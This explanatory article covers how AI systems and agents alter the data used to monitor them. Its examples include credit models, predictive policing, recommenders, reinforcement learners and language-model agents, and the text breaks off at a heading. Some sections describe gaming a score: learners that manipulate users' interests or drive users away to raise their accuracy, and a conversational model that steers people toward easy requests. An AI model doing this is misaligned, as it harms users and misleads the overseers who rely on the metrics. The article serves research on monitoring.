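# AI agents that change their own data, and what this demands of model monitoring

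## What does it mean for an agent to change its own data?

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as granting a loan or placing a trade, instead of only giving a person a forecast. Companies monitor agents by comparing records of their recent behaviour with records from an earlier period. This comparison is fairly simple when a system doesn't affect what it records, as with a model that forecasts rain, but much harder when an agent's own actions helped produce the records.

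A bank might use an agent to set credit card limits. The agent estimates how likely each applicant is to default, or stop repaying, and gives higher limits to those it considers less likely to. Some creditworthy customers who get a low limit go to another bank, so those who stay are disproportionately people nobody else would lend to. A few of them miss a payment in a bad month that a higher limit would have carried them through. Some customers with high limits run up debts they would not otherwise have had, and a few of them default. A year later, the bank uses its new records of defaults to score the agent and train the next version, although the agent's own limits changed who borrowed and who defaulted.

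The usual example in the research literature is interest rates. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default, charges a high rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds the reverse case, in which a model with lower risk estimates leads the lender to offer cheaper loans, and some borrowers who used to look risky then repay. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, think a bank could perhaps fix this problem by predicting default at a given interest rate. They think it is harder to deal with customers who may change their payment patterns because a model is scoring them, after which the correlations in the old records no longer hold.

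The *data-generating process* is the mechanism in the world that produces the inputs and outcomes a system records. Statisticians write it as a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for a customer's features, such as income and payment history, and Y for the outcome. They often split it into P(X), which describes who the customers are, and P(Y | X), which describes how customers with given features behave. Credit limits change P(X) when they lead customers to leave for another bank, and P(Y | X) when they cause customers to default.

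A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. The bank's policy turns an application into a credit limit. *Stationarity* is the assumption that the data-generating process stays the same over time. It can fail because of external or self-induced drift. *External drift* is a change in the data that would have happened without the system. For example, a factory closes, and its workers fall behind on their card payments whatever their limits are. *Self-induced drift* is a change that the system's own outputs or actions cause.

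Real data usually contain both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, who call them exogenous and endogenous shift, combine them in one formula:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here θ is the model in use, and D(θ) is the distribution of data it causes. Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect and may change from one period t to the next. The weight αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ.

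The bank cannot tell from its records what caused a change in the default rate. In this formula, suppose α is one half and the default rate rises from 4% to 6%. Defaults in the part that responds to the agent may have risen to 8% while the outside part stayed at 4%, or the outside part may have risen to 8% while the agent's part stayed at 4%. The total is 6% in both cases, but in the first the bank should reconsider its limits, and in the second it should probably look at the economy. In practice, the bank does not know α either.

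Self-induced drift is not always a fault. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in the hope that a timely prediction will help prevent it. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on them. If the help works, many of the predictions turn out wrong, and a district could restore their accuracy only by withdrawing the help.

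### The ordinary monitoring cycle

*Passive monitoring* means comparing logged inputs, outputs and outcomes with a baseline, as if the system had no part in producing them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains well how engineers do this for ordinary predictive models. When they run the same cycle on the credit agent, they make an assumption at every step about where the data came from.

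Engineers begin by fixing a baseline, or reference batch, which is either test data held back from training or records from an earlier period in which the model did acceptably well. The baseline shows what customers were like under an older policy, because loan officers or a previous version of the agent were setting limits then too. Engineers nevertheless assume that it shows what customers are like in general.

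They then cut the incoming stream into windows of a day or a week and compare the inputs in each window with the baseline. They usually use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. The comparison reveals changes in the outside world only if the mix of applicants doesn't depend on what the agent did last month. A bank that becomes known for low limits will soon fail to meet this condition, because its reputation affects who applies.

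Engineers then wait for the outcome. Leest and colleagues note that a fraud may come to light only after a manual investigation or a chargeback, and a loan default only months after the lending decision. This delay is a well-known problem. A less obvious one is that engineers treat the outcome as a fact about the customer alone, when it also depends on the limit the customer was given. For applicants the agent turned away, there is no repayment record at all.

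Once outcomes are in, the engineers compute accuracy by comparing them with the predictions. But the prediction determined the limit, and the limit affected the outcome, so the outcome is not the independent check they assume it is, and the measured accuracy can be too high or too low. Teams that cannot wait for outcomes sometimes estimate accuracy by importance weighting, which reweights the old labelled records so that their mix of features matches the current mix. This method requires P(Y | X) to stay the same, and new limits are liable to change it.

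If the input test or the accuracy figure crosses some threshold, an alarm goes to the engineer on call, who has to work out what changed. Leest and colleagues list two sources of change. The population may have shifted, or the data pipeline may have broken, for instance when a failed join between two tables leaves values missing. That list suits the problem they study, but the credit agent also changes its own data, so an engineer who works from the list will attribute the agent's effects to the customers.

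The last step is repair or retraining. Recent data describe conditions under the old model, but an engineer who retrains on them assumes that they also describe the conditions in which the new model will operate. When the bank deploys the new model, the limits change and customers respond again.

Leest and colleagues give some figures for the harm done by mistaking the source of a change, though for a different pair of sources. They tested a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one test they oversampled inactive users to imitate a real change in behaviour. In the other they set the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows to imitate a failed join. They then estimated the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using current outcomes.

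Importance weighting treats every shift as a change in the population. Its average error was 0.01 for the behaviour change, against 0.12 for assuming that the score had not moved. For the failed join, its error was 0.16, against 0.09 for assuming no change. Optimal transport, a method that treats the shift as a change in how the pipeline records people, had an error of 0.05 on the failed join and 0.41 on the behaviour change. In both cases, correcting for the wrong source was worse than making no correction. The experiment contains no self-induced drift, and the sizes of these errors can't safely be applied to agents. Still, a monitoring team that leaves a source out altogether seems unlikely to do better than one that confuses two sources it knows about.

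### What "non-passive" adds

*Non-passive monitoring* models the system's effect on its data and, when necessary, intervenes to measure or limit that effect. It is needed partly because of the data and partly because of the monitoring itself.

The agent has already influenced the default file when the bank's engineers receive it, because every row records a customer under a credit limit the agent chose. Data cleaning does not help, since the rows correctly record who defaulted and who repaid. The file does not show how the same customers would have behaved under other limits.

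The monitor's alarms, overrides and retraining then become part of the feedback loop too. Suppose an alarm in March shows defaults rising among customers under 25, and the bank's staff freeze limit increases for that group. By June, defaults have fallen and the dashboard looks healthy, but the agent's policy hasn't changed. Anyone who uses the June figures to judge the agent would credit it with an improvement that the staff made.

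Overrides have a similar effect on single cases. For example, a loan officer raises a customer's limit from the $500 the agent proposed to $2,000, and the customer repays. The file now pairs the agent's high risk estimate with a good outcome, but the bank doesn't know whether the customer would also have repaid at $500. A new version of the agent that learns from many such rows will give lower risk estimates to similar people.

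Theorists have analysed retraining more carefully than the other responses. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes private updates, which engineers compute offline, from public updates, which they deploy. Only public updates change the data, so an operator has to choose how often to deploy. "Greedy" deployment releases a new model after every update, while "lazy" deployment collects more data under the current model and refines the update before releasing it. In the results the survey reports, greedy deployment works well when the model has a weak effect on its data, and lazy deployment settles faster when the effect is strong. The bank's retraining schedule is therefore one cause of the drift its engineers are trying to track. Alarms and overrides are harder to analyse because people decide on them case by case, but they affect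 the data in the same way.

### Forerunners in economics

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani replied formally in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the number ŷ, then a public forecast is correct when R(ŷ) = ŷ.

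Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that results from publishing a forecast ŷ. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one forecast comes true when published. R(0) cannot be below 0 and R(1) cannot be above 1, so the curve of R must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. For example, suppose that publishing a forecast default rate of ŷ leads to an actual rate of 2% plus half of ŷ. A forecast of 2% is wrong because 3% of customers then default, but a forecast of 4% comes true.

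The continuity condition matters for monitoring because any alarm that triggers a firm response at a threshold can make the outcome jump. Suppose instead that the bank tightens its limits whenever the forecast is 5% or more, and that 3% of customers then default. If 7% default when the forecast is lower, no forecast can be correct.

Later economists qualified the result. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that to find the correct number the forecaster has to know all of R, including the extent to which people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a more general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. By contrast, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,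 Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. Jordan's and Perdomo's results use different frameworks and need not contradict each other. Perdomo also finds that these accurate predictions are often undesirable, which is more troubling for anyone who monitors by accuracy.

Grunberg and Modigliani had considered the publication of a forecast, and Goodhart added that using a measure for control can destroy the relation that made it useful. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that in 1970, at the Bank of England, he helped to estimate what looked like a stable relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years, the relation for broad money, the Bank's main measure, had broken down. He attributes this largely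 to banks competing for deposits with higher interest rates under the new regime. Similar relations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a 1975 footnote, he joked that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

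Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that self-induced drift is different from Goodhart's law, although people sometimes equate the two, and they seem to be right. For example, drivers who follow a navigation system onto a quiet side road can jam it without gaming any measure.

Lucas turned such observations into a general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists of the time estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, then used them to simulate new government policies while holding the behavioural parameters fixed. Lucas objected that these parameters reflect decisions people make based on the policy they expect, so they change when the policy changes. He also accepted that some drift has other causes, such as new technology, which was already close to the distinction between self-induced and external drift.

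Lucas's remarks on forecasting apply even more directly to monitoring. Forecasters in the 1970s refitted their equations often, and when recent errors all ran in one direction, they shifted the intercept to compensate. Lucas agreed that this produced good short-term forecasts, but denied that this accuracy was evidence about the effects of a different policy. Retraining is much the same practice, so the same objection applies. A credit model that engineers refit every quarter may track defaults closely and still be no guide to what would happen if the bank doubled everyone's credit limit.

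Machine learning took up the problem late. Its standard formulation has engineers choose the model with the lowest expected loss on a fixed distribution D. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model θ, and so founded *performative prediction*, the formal study of predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. The quantity to minimise becomes the performative risk:

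PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a customer's features and outcome together, and ℓ is the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model now appears in both the loss and the data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast this theory with the older economics, which studied a single public forecast of an aggregate such as a price. A credit model instead makes a separate prediction for each customer, and these individual predictions change behaviour. They can change the features as well as the outcomes. The theory also does not assume that anyone could predict perfectly in private, so it fits a bank better than it fits Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster. Researchers can also use it to study whether retraining settles, which depends on how strongly the data respond to the model.

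The basic version is clear but restrictive. D(θ) depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. A bank's data can differ the second time, because its customers remember last year's limits and still owe last year's debts, and some have since lost their jobs. Lee and Zrnic's formula accounts for the job losses as external drift. Accounting for the old debts requires a further extension, in which the data also depend on the models that the bank deployed before.

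## By what routes do a model's decisions return as data?

In the theory of performative prediction, D(θ) stands for all of a model's effects on its data, whatever the path. A bank that monitors a credit agent also needs to know the path, because it determines which part of the records changes and how soon. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by the step of the decision process that a decision alters.

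### Five feedback loops

The process begins when someone from a larger population applies for a loan. The bank can't observe the applicant's underlying attributes that matter to the decision, such as a real ability to repay, so it decides from features it can observe, such as a credit score. The finished case may later join the training data for the next model. A decision can feed back into this process at five places.

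| Loop | What the decision alters | Example in lending | When the effect shows in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process | People from a group that the bank often refuses stop applying | In later rounds of applications |
| Individual | The person's underlying attributes | A loan pays for training, and the borrower earns more | When the person's later features or outcomes reflect the change |
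| Feature | The measurements of the person, X | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | At the next decision that uses the score |
| Outcome | The outcome Y, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate causes a default | In the same round, as soon as the outcome is known |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | The bank learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected ones would have | At the next retraining or evaluation |

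Pagan and colleagues note that sampling loops act with a delay, while outcome loops act immediately. The timing of the other three follows from where each occurs in the process.

Sampling loops can be especially hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that understands native speakers better than non-native speakers. If non-native speakers stop using it, the company's new recordings come mostly from native speakers. The next version may then understand non-native speakers even less well, and the company will have few recordings that would reveal the problem.

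People can also change their behaviour deliberately to get better decisions, which Pagan and colleagues call an *adversarial* loop. A loan applicant might open several credit lines to improve a credit score without becoming any more able to repay, which creates an adversarial feature loop. A student who responds to a college's published admission rule by learning the material creates an adversarial individual loop, because the student's actual preparation improves. Drilling for the test would change only the score and so weaken its relation to ability, whereas learning the material can leave that relation intact. All the adversarial examples in the 24 papers belong to these two loops. The difference between the loops matters to anyone using the score, but Pagan and colleagues complain that many papers blur it.

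Pagan and colleagues also simulated each loop on a platform that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users. In the sampling simulation, users who did not get the recommendation left, and the newcomers who replaced them tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps. In the feature simulation, new clicks corrected the platform's initial underestimate of one group's interest. In the outcome simulation, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. The retrained model learned to predict clicks, but its estimates of users' real interest ended up wrong by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

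In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a synthesis of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak adopt this classification and add the direction of the effect. A loop is *self-fulfilling* if decisions help bring about the predicted outcome, as when a high interest rate causes a default. Retraining then leads the model to overestimate the risk. A loop is *self-negating* if decisions prevent the predicted outcome, as clinical alerts can do when they change treatment. Retraining then leads the model to underestimate the risk for people who would get no help. An outcome loop can be of either kind, so an engineer who has found the route must still determine the direction of the effect.

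Several loops can operate together, and lending can have all five. Agents that keep a memory or use tools have further routes. A different system may also change a model's data. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza cases from search queries and predicted too many from 2011 to 2014. Many people blamed Google's search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu queries to people who did not have flu. If they were right, engineers who examined only the flu model would not have found the cause.

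### Lending and the missing repayment records

In lending, the model loop is called the *selective labels problem*. A label is the recorded outcome a model learns from, and a bank gets repayment labels only for applicants it approves. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the bank approves 600, and 30 of those default. The recorded default rate is 5%. If the bank had approved everybody, the rate could have been from 3% (if all 400 rejected applicants had repaid) to 43% (if none had). More records of approved customers would not narrow this range.

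The gap also means that the bank's overestimates of risk can last longer than its underestimates. Say the bank rejects any group of applicants whose estimated default rate is above 10%. It estimates 6% for shop workers, whose true rate is 12%, and 12% for self-employed people, whose true rate is 6%. It lends to the shop workers, sees the defaults, and corrects its estimate. It never lends to the self-employed, so its estimate for them stays at 12% however often it retrains its model, unless it can infer something about them from other groups.

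Pagan and colleagues found a milder version of this when they simulated the model loop. The platform collected people's reactions only to items it had recommended. Its error soon fell to nearly zero for the keener group but stayed high much longer for the other group. The second group's error eventually fell only because noise in the features occasionally led the platform to recommend an item to someone in that group. A bank can create such exceptions on purpose by approving a few applicants at random.

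A bank can't tell from its own files how much the missing labels distort its model. Similarly, employers learn only how well the people they hired perform, and courts learn only whether the prisoners they released offend again.

### Policing and the urn

Police departments have a related problem because officers discover crime mainly where they patrol. Unlike a bank that never lends to a group, a department may patrol every district and still have a badly distorted record of crime.

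In the best-known demonstration, now a decade old, Lum and Isaac applied a crime-forecasting algorithm to Oakland's police records of drug crime. The algorithm was published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its grid square, and the increase then fades. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest.

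Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm choose squares for extra patrols on every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The extra patrols added nothing to the records, so this result involves no feedback. To study feedback, they reran the year, raising the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The forecasts for those squares exceeded the forecasts for the rest by a growing margin. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not that they do.

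Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports instead of arrests and did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human-rights research group where she worked. She said that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. She also argued that even representative records would become unrepresentative once the algorithm directed the patrols. The study is still limited because it did not use any forecasts that PredPol had given to a police department, as the news outlet The Markup (2021) pointed out.

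*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

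Suppose the districts have equal crime, every visit uncovers one crime, and the urn starts with three red balls and two black ones. On the first day the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If the officer goes there, the urn then holds four red and two black, and the chance rises to 67%. Another visit to A brings it to 71%. If a black ball comes up on the third day, the urn then holds five red and three black, and the chance of visiting A falls to 62.5%.

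As the urn fills, each new ball changes the share of red balls less, and the share settles, but usually not at the correct value of one half. Ensign and colleagues apply a theorem by which the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. For Beta(3, 2), the average is 60%, the same as the starting share, but in about three runs out of ten the share of red ends up below one half. So when the districts are equal, the loop on average neither enlarges nor corrects the initial bias, though the result of any one run depends on chance.

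The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn eventually sends practically every patrol to B. The reason is easier to see with a bigger difference and patrols sent in batches. Suppose the rates are 40% for A and 60% for B, and the department divides 100 visits in each round according to the previous round's finds.

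| Round | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 16 | 36 | 69% |
| 3 | 30.8 | 69.2 | 12.3 | 41.5 | 77% |
| 4 | 22.9 | 77.1 | 9.1 | 46.3 | 84% |

The department reaches the correct share of 60% after one round because it visited both districts equally. From then on it counts B's higher crime rate twice, once in the finds per visit and again in the number of visits, so the ratio of B's finds to A's grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. In the urn, old balls slow this process but do not change where it ends. Total finds meanwhile rise from 50 to 55, so a dashboard of crimes found per patrol would show an improvement. This might satisfy a department that wanted only to find as many crimes as possible, but Ensign and colleagues assume that a district's share of the police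 should match its share of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. The two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379 balls, and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The busier area should therefore have received 56.7% of patrols, but when the data contained only crimes that officers discovered, it ended up with all the patrols. Residents can report crimes even where there are no patrols, and including these reports reduces the error without removing it. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols in the long run.

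Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the department draws another ball and adds one for the crime only if the two colours differ, so it discards a larger share of crimes from the district it patrols more often. In round 2 of the table, it would keep 40% of the 36 crimes found in B and 60% of the 16 found in A. That leaves 14.4 and 9.6, which returns B's share to 60%. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, giving less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. Both methods depend on knowing the *propensity*, the probability that a given case receives a given action.

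When Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, its forecasts swung widely and did not settle at the right ratio. After they filtered the discovered crimes in this way, without altering the algorithm itself, the forecasts stayed around the right ratio, though with a lot of noise. The main weakness is the assumption that both discovered and reported crimes track the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail without it, and there is good reason to doubt the assumption. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims seldom reported crimes got fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

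Field evidence on policing is much thinner and does not settle whether the feedback loop runs away. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. The Markup notes that PredPol's founders conducted this research. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol, drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. On the algorithm's days, arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high, and crime there was also higher. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly.

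These results are evidence against the idea that the algorithm's maps immediately skewed arrests, but they are much weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used burglaries and car crimes that the public had reported, so arrests did not go back into it. The two kinds of day also alternated within the same divisions, so any gradual change in the crime records could have affected both. Semsar and colleagues likewise object that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds in arrests or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

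The newest simulation, by Semsar and colleagues, compared predictive policing in Baltimore with hot spots policing, an older practice of sending officers to areas with high recorded crime. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive system was more accurate and, on average, less biased. But its bias grew faster, so it could become the more biased of the two in a longer simulation. Hot spots policing also relies on recorded crime, so removing the algorithm would not remove the feedback loop. In some cases the bias sent too many patrols to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland, so results from one city are a poor guide to another.

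### Recommendation and the narrowing of choice

Recommender systems also learn from choices they have influenced. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users who each picked one item per round. Users knew most of what they would like, but were more likely to pick items near the top of the recommended list. Chaney and colleagues tried six systems, including one that recommended at random and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true preferences, and averaged the results over ten simulated communities.

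In one set of runs, each system trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other set, each system began training after ten rounds and retrained in every one of the remaining 90. Each user's similarity to the most similar other user was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one of them had chosen. After a single training, similarity rose slightly above the ideal system's level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, every system except the random one made users more alike than the ideal system did, without making them better off. Users who benefited less tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

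Chaney and colleagues fixed the users' preferences in advance, so their simulation had no individual loop. Rankings that influenced choices, and retraining on those choices, were enough to produce the extra similarity. On a real platform, tastes may change as well, and the simulation can't show how large the combined effect would be. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to offset the influence of earlier recommendations made users better off and less alike, which is encouraging for the kind of correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed.

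Later work uses records from real platforms but still simulates the feedback. Using Amazon purchase data, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that individual shoppers bought a wider variety of things over time, while the community as a whole bought a narrower one as demand concentrated on a few popular items. Some, but not all, recommenders also made shoppers' purchases more alike. A company that tracked only the variety in each customer's purchases would think its recommender was broadening demand. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) adds that how often people adopt recommendations mainly affects the baseline level of diversity, not its long-term course, so a team could misjudge the trend from a single snapshot.

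*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an intervention made a recommender take in fresh and more informative data about its users. According to the paper, the system could then correct its mistaken assumptions about what people liked, and its recommendations improved in the long run. The responses came from real users, whereas Chaney and colleagues had to assume them. The result suggests that a live recommender can get stuck with a poor estimate of what its users like, even while it constantly collects new data from them.

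## How do learning agents and language-model agents shape what they later see?

A credit model can treat each application as a separate case, but many agents act in situations that their earlier actions have affected. Engineers often train such agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards for the results. The agent's situation is called its state, s. A model of the environment lists the reward for each action and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

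### Visiting different states and changing the response

Suppose a bank uses an agent to contact customers who are behind on their payments. Every month, 5% of the customers who are up to date fall behind. A text message gets 20% of late customers to catch up by the next month, and a phone call gets 45%. If the agent always sends texts, the share of customers who are behind settles at 20%, because at that level the number falling behind each month equals the number catching up. If it always phones, the share settles at 10%.

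The bank could have calculated both figures from the same list of probabilities before the agent made any calls. Switching from texts to calls changes how often the agent encounters late customers, but not how they respond to a text or a call. A monitor that compares this month's share of late customers with last year's would still raise an alarm.

Now suppose that customers learn to recognise the bank's number and stop answering. A call now gets only 20% of customers who are behind to catch up, and the share who are behind climbs back to 20%. The state and the action are the same, but the transition probability has changed, so any plan based on the old list will be wrong. A change of policy can always change which states an agent visits, but it makes a fixed model of the environment wrong only when it also changes how the environment responds. Theorists study this case as *performative reinforcement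 learning*.

The distinction is less clear in practice. An agent that has only ever sent texts has no records of calls, so the bank would have to guess the 45%, even if that figure never changed. The distinction also depends on what the bank counts as part of the state. If customers stop answering after the fifth call, adding the number of past calls to the state makes the list fixed again. But the bank has to know that past calls matter, and customers may also hear about the calls from each other.

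Other learning agents cause the same difficulty, as Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, shows for a single agent in a game with fixed rules. The probabilities this agent faces are an average over what the others do:

Pₑ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) πₑ(b | s)

Here b stands for the other agents' actions and πₑ for their policy in episode e. The rules P never change, but πₑ changes as the others learn, so Pₑ changes too. This can happen even if the agent itself isn't learning. The drift is self-induced if the others are adapting to the agent's behaviour, and external if they would have changed anyway.

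Malenfant's analysis also implies that a small change in the probability of events can become a larger one when researchers study only an agent's successes. Suppose the agent succeeds in a fifth of its episodes, and most of those successes follow a pattern, such as finding a key before reaching a door. If other agents' learning changes the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, the share of successes that follow the pattern can still fall by as much as 10 points, because the bound on that fall is the 2-point change divided by the success rate.

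### The incentive to make inputs easier

In the examples so far, drift has been a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner will cause drift because drift improves its score. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by predicting more accurately, but also by changing its users' interests or driving some users away, until the remaining users are easy to predict. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which is a kind of self-induced drift. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

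In the first of their two very small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for each gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25, because the error on that number rises from 1 to about 1.25 while the error on the first disappears.

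In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. The agent is trained only on the current reward, so it is supposed to defect.

With ordinary training, learners passed both tests and almost never gave up present score for future score. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Learners now failed often, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, although the performance measure had not changed. A learner's earlier actions partly determined its results, so copying favoured learners that had happened to make their own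 task easier.

The problem could also arise without any copying. Krueger and colleagues set a simple Q-learning agent, which estimates the reward for each action from experience, to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperation, which earns nothing, and from defecting after defection, which loses half a point. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection or better in those data, even though defection earns more whatever the previous move was.

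Krueger and colleagues largely removed the effect in both tests by *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, the benefit then goes to whichever learner takes its place. But with ten learners swapped after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

They also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users returned more often if they liked what they saw, so some drift was certain under any training method. Over 20 runs, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The mix usually collapsed to one type of user after a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only at accuracies above 60%,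 and less below that level. Context swapping did not work well here, so its success in the small tests is weak evidence that it would work on a real platform.

These experiments used toy environments, so they do not establish that any live recommender has improved its accuracy by driving users away. They do give a reason to distrust accuracy as evidence that a recommender has a good model of its users. A company that runs several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best quarterly figures is also using a crude form of population-based selection, even if each version learns in the ordinary way.

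### Different behaviour from the same weights

The learners in these experiments changed their own parameters. A language-model agent can change its behaviour without doing that. Its *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they may stay the same for months after deployment. But the model's output also depends on its *context*, the text it receives at each step, which can include instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and the results of using tools. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write this as:

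eₖ ~ π_θ(· | τₖ, Cₖ)

A language-model agent's actions and observations during a task depend on both its weights and the material it retrieves. If that material includes things the agent wrote during earlier tasks, the agent may handle the same task differently in March and in September, even with the same weights. Its policy has then changed, and engineers can't measure the change by comparing weights.

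*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) makes a similar point about the inventories in which banks register their models. A bank can describe a credit scorecard's inputs when it registers the scorecard, but it can't do this for an agent that reads changing documents, receives other agents' outputs, chooses its own tools and writes to databases.

People's requests are also part of the context, and they depend on how the agent answered before. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two models that draft emails for 100 users each. In the first round, both produce a usable draft for 90 of the 100 routine requests. The older model's usable drafts are mostly generic, so 80 of its users make another routine request and 10 try a difficult one. The newer model's are mostly excellent, so 80 of its users try a difficult request and 10 make another routine one. The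 two models are equally good at routine requests, but the newer model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the older one. The newer model still has a lower overall success rate in the second round, 72% against 83%, because more of its requests are difficult.

Users in this example follow one fixed rule throughout, so the models differ only in which requests they receive. Li also considers users who have learned from an old model not to ask for certain things. If a new model can do those things, a live trial may not show the improvement at first because nobody asks for them. Conversely, a conversational model can raise its average by steering people towards easy requests without answering any request better, so it has the same incentive as the recommender.

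### Conversation history

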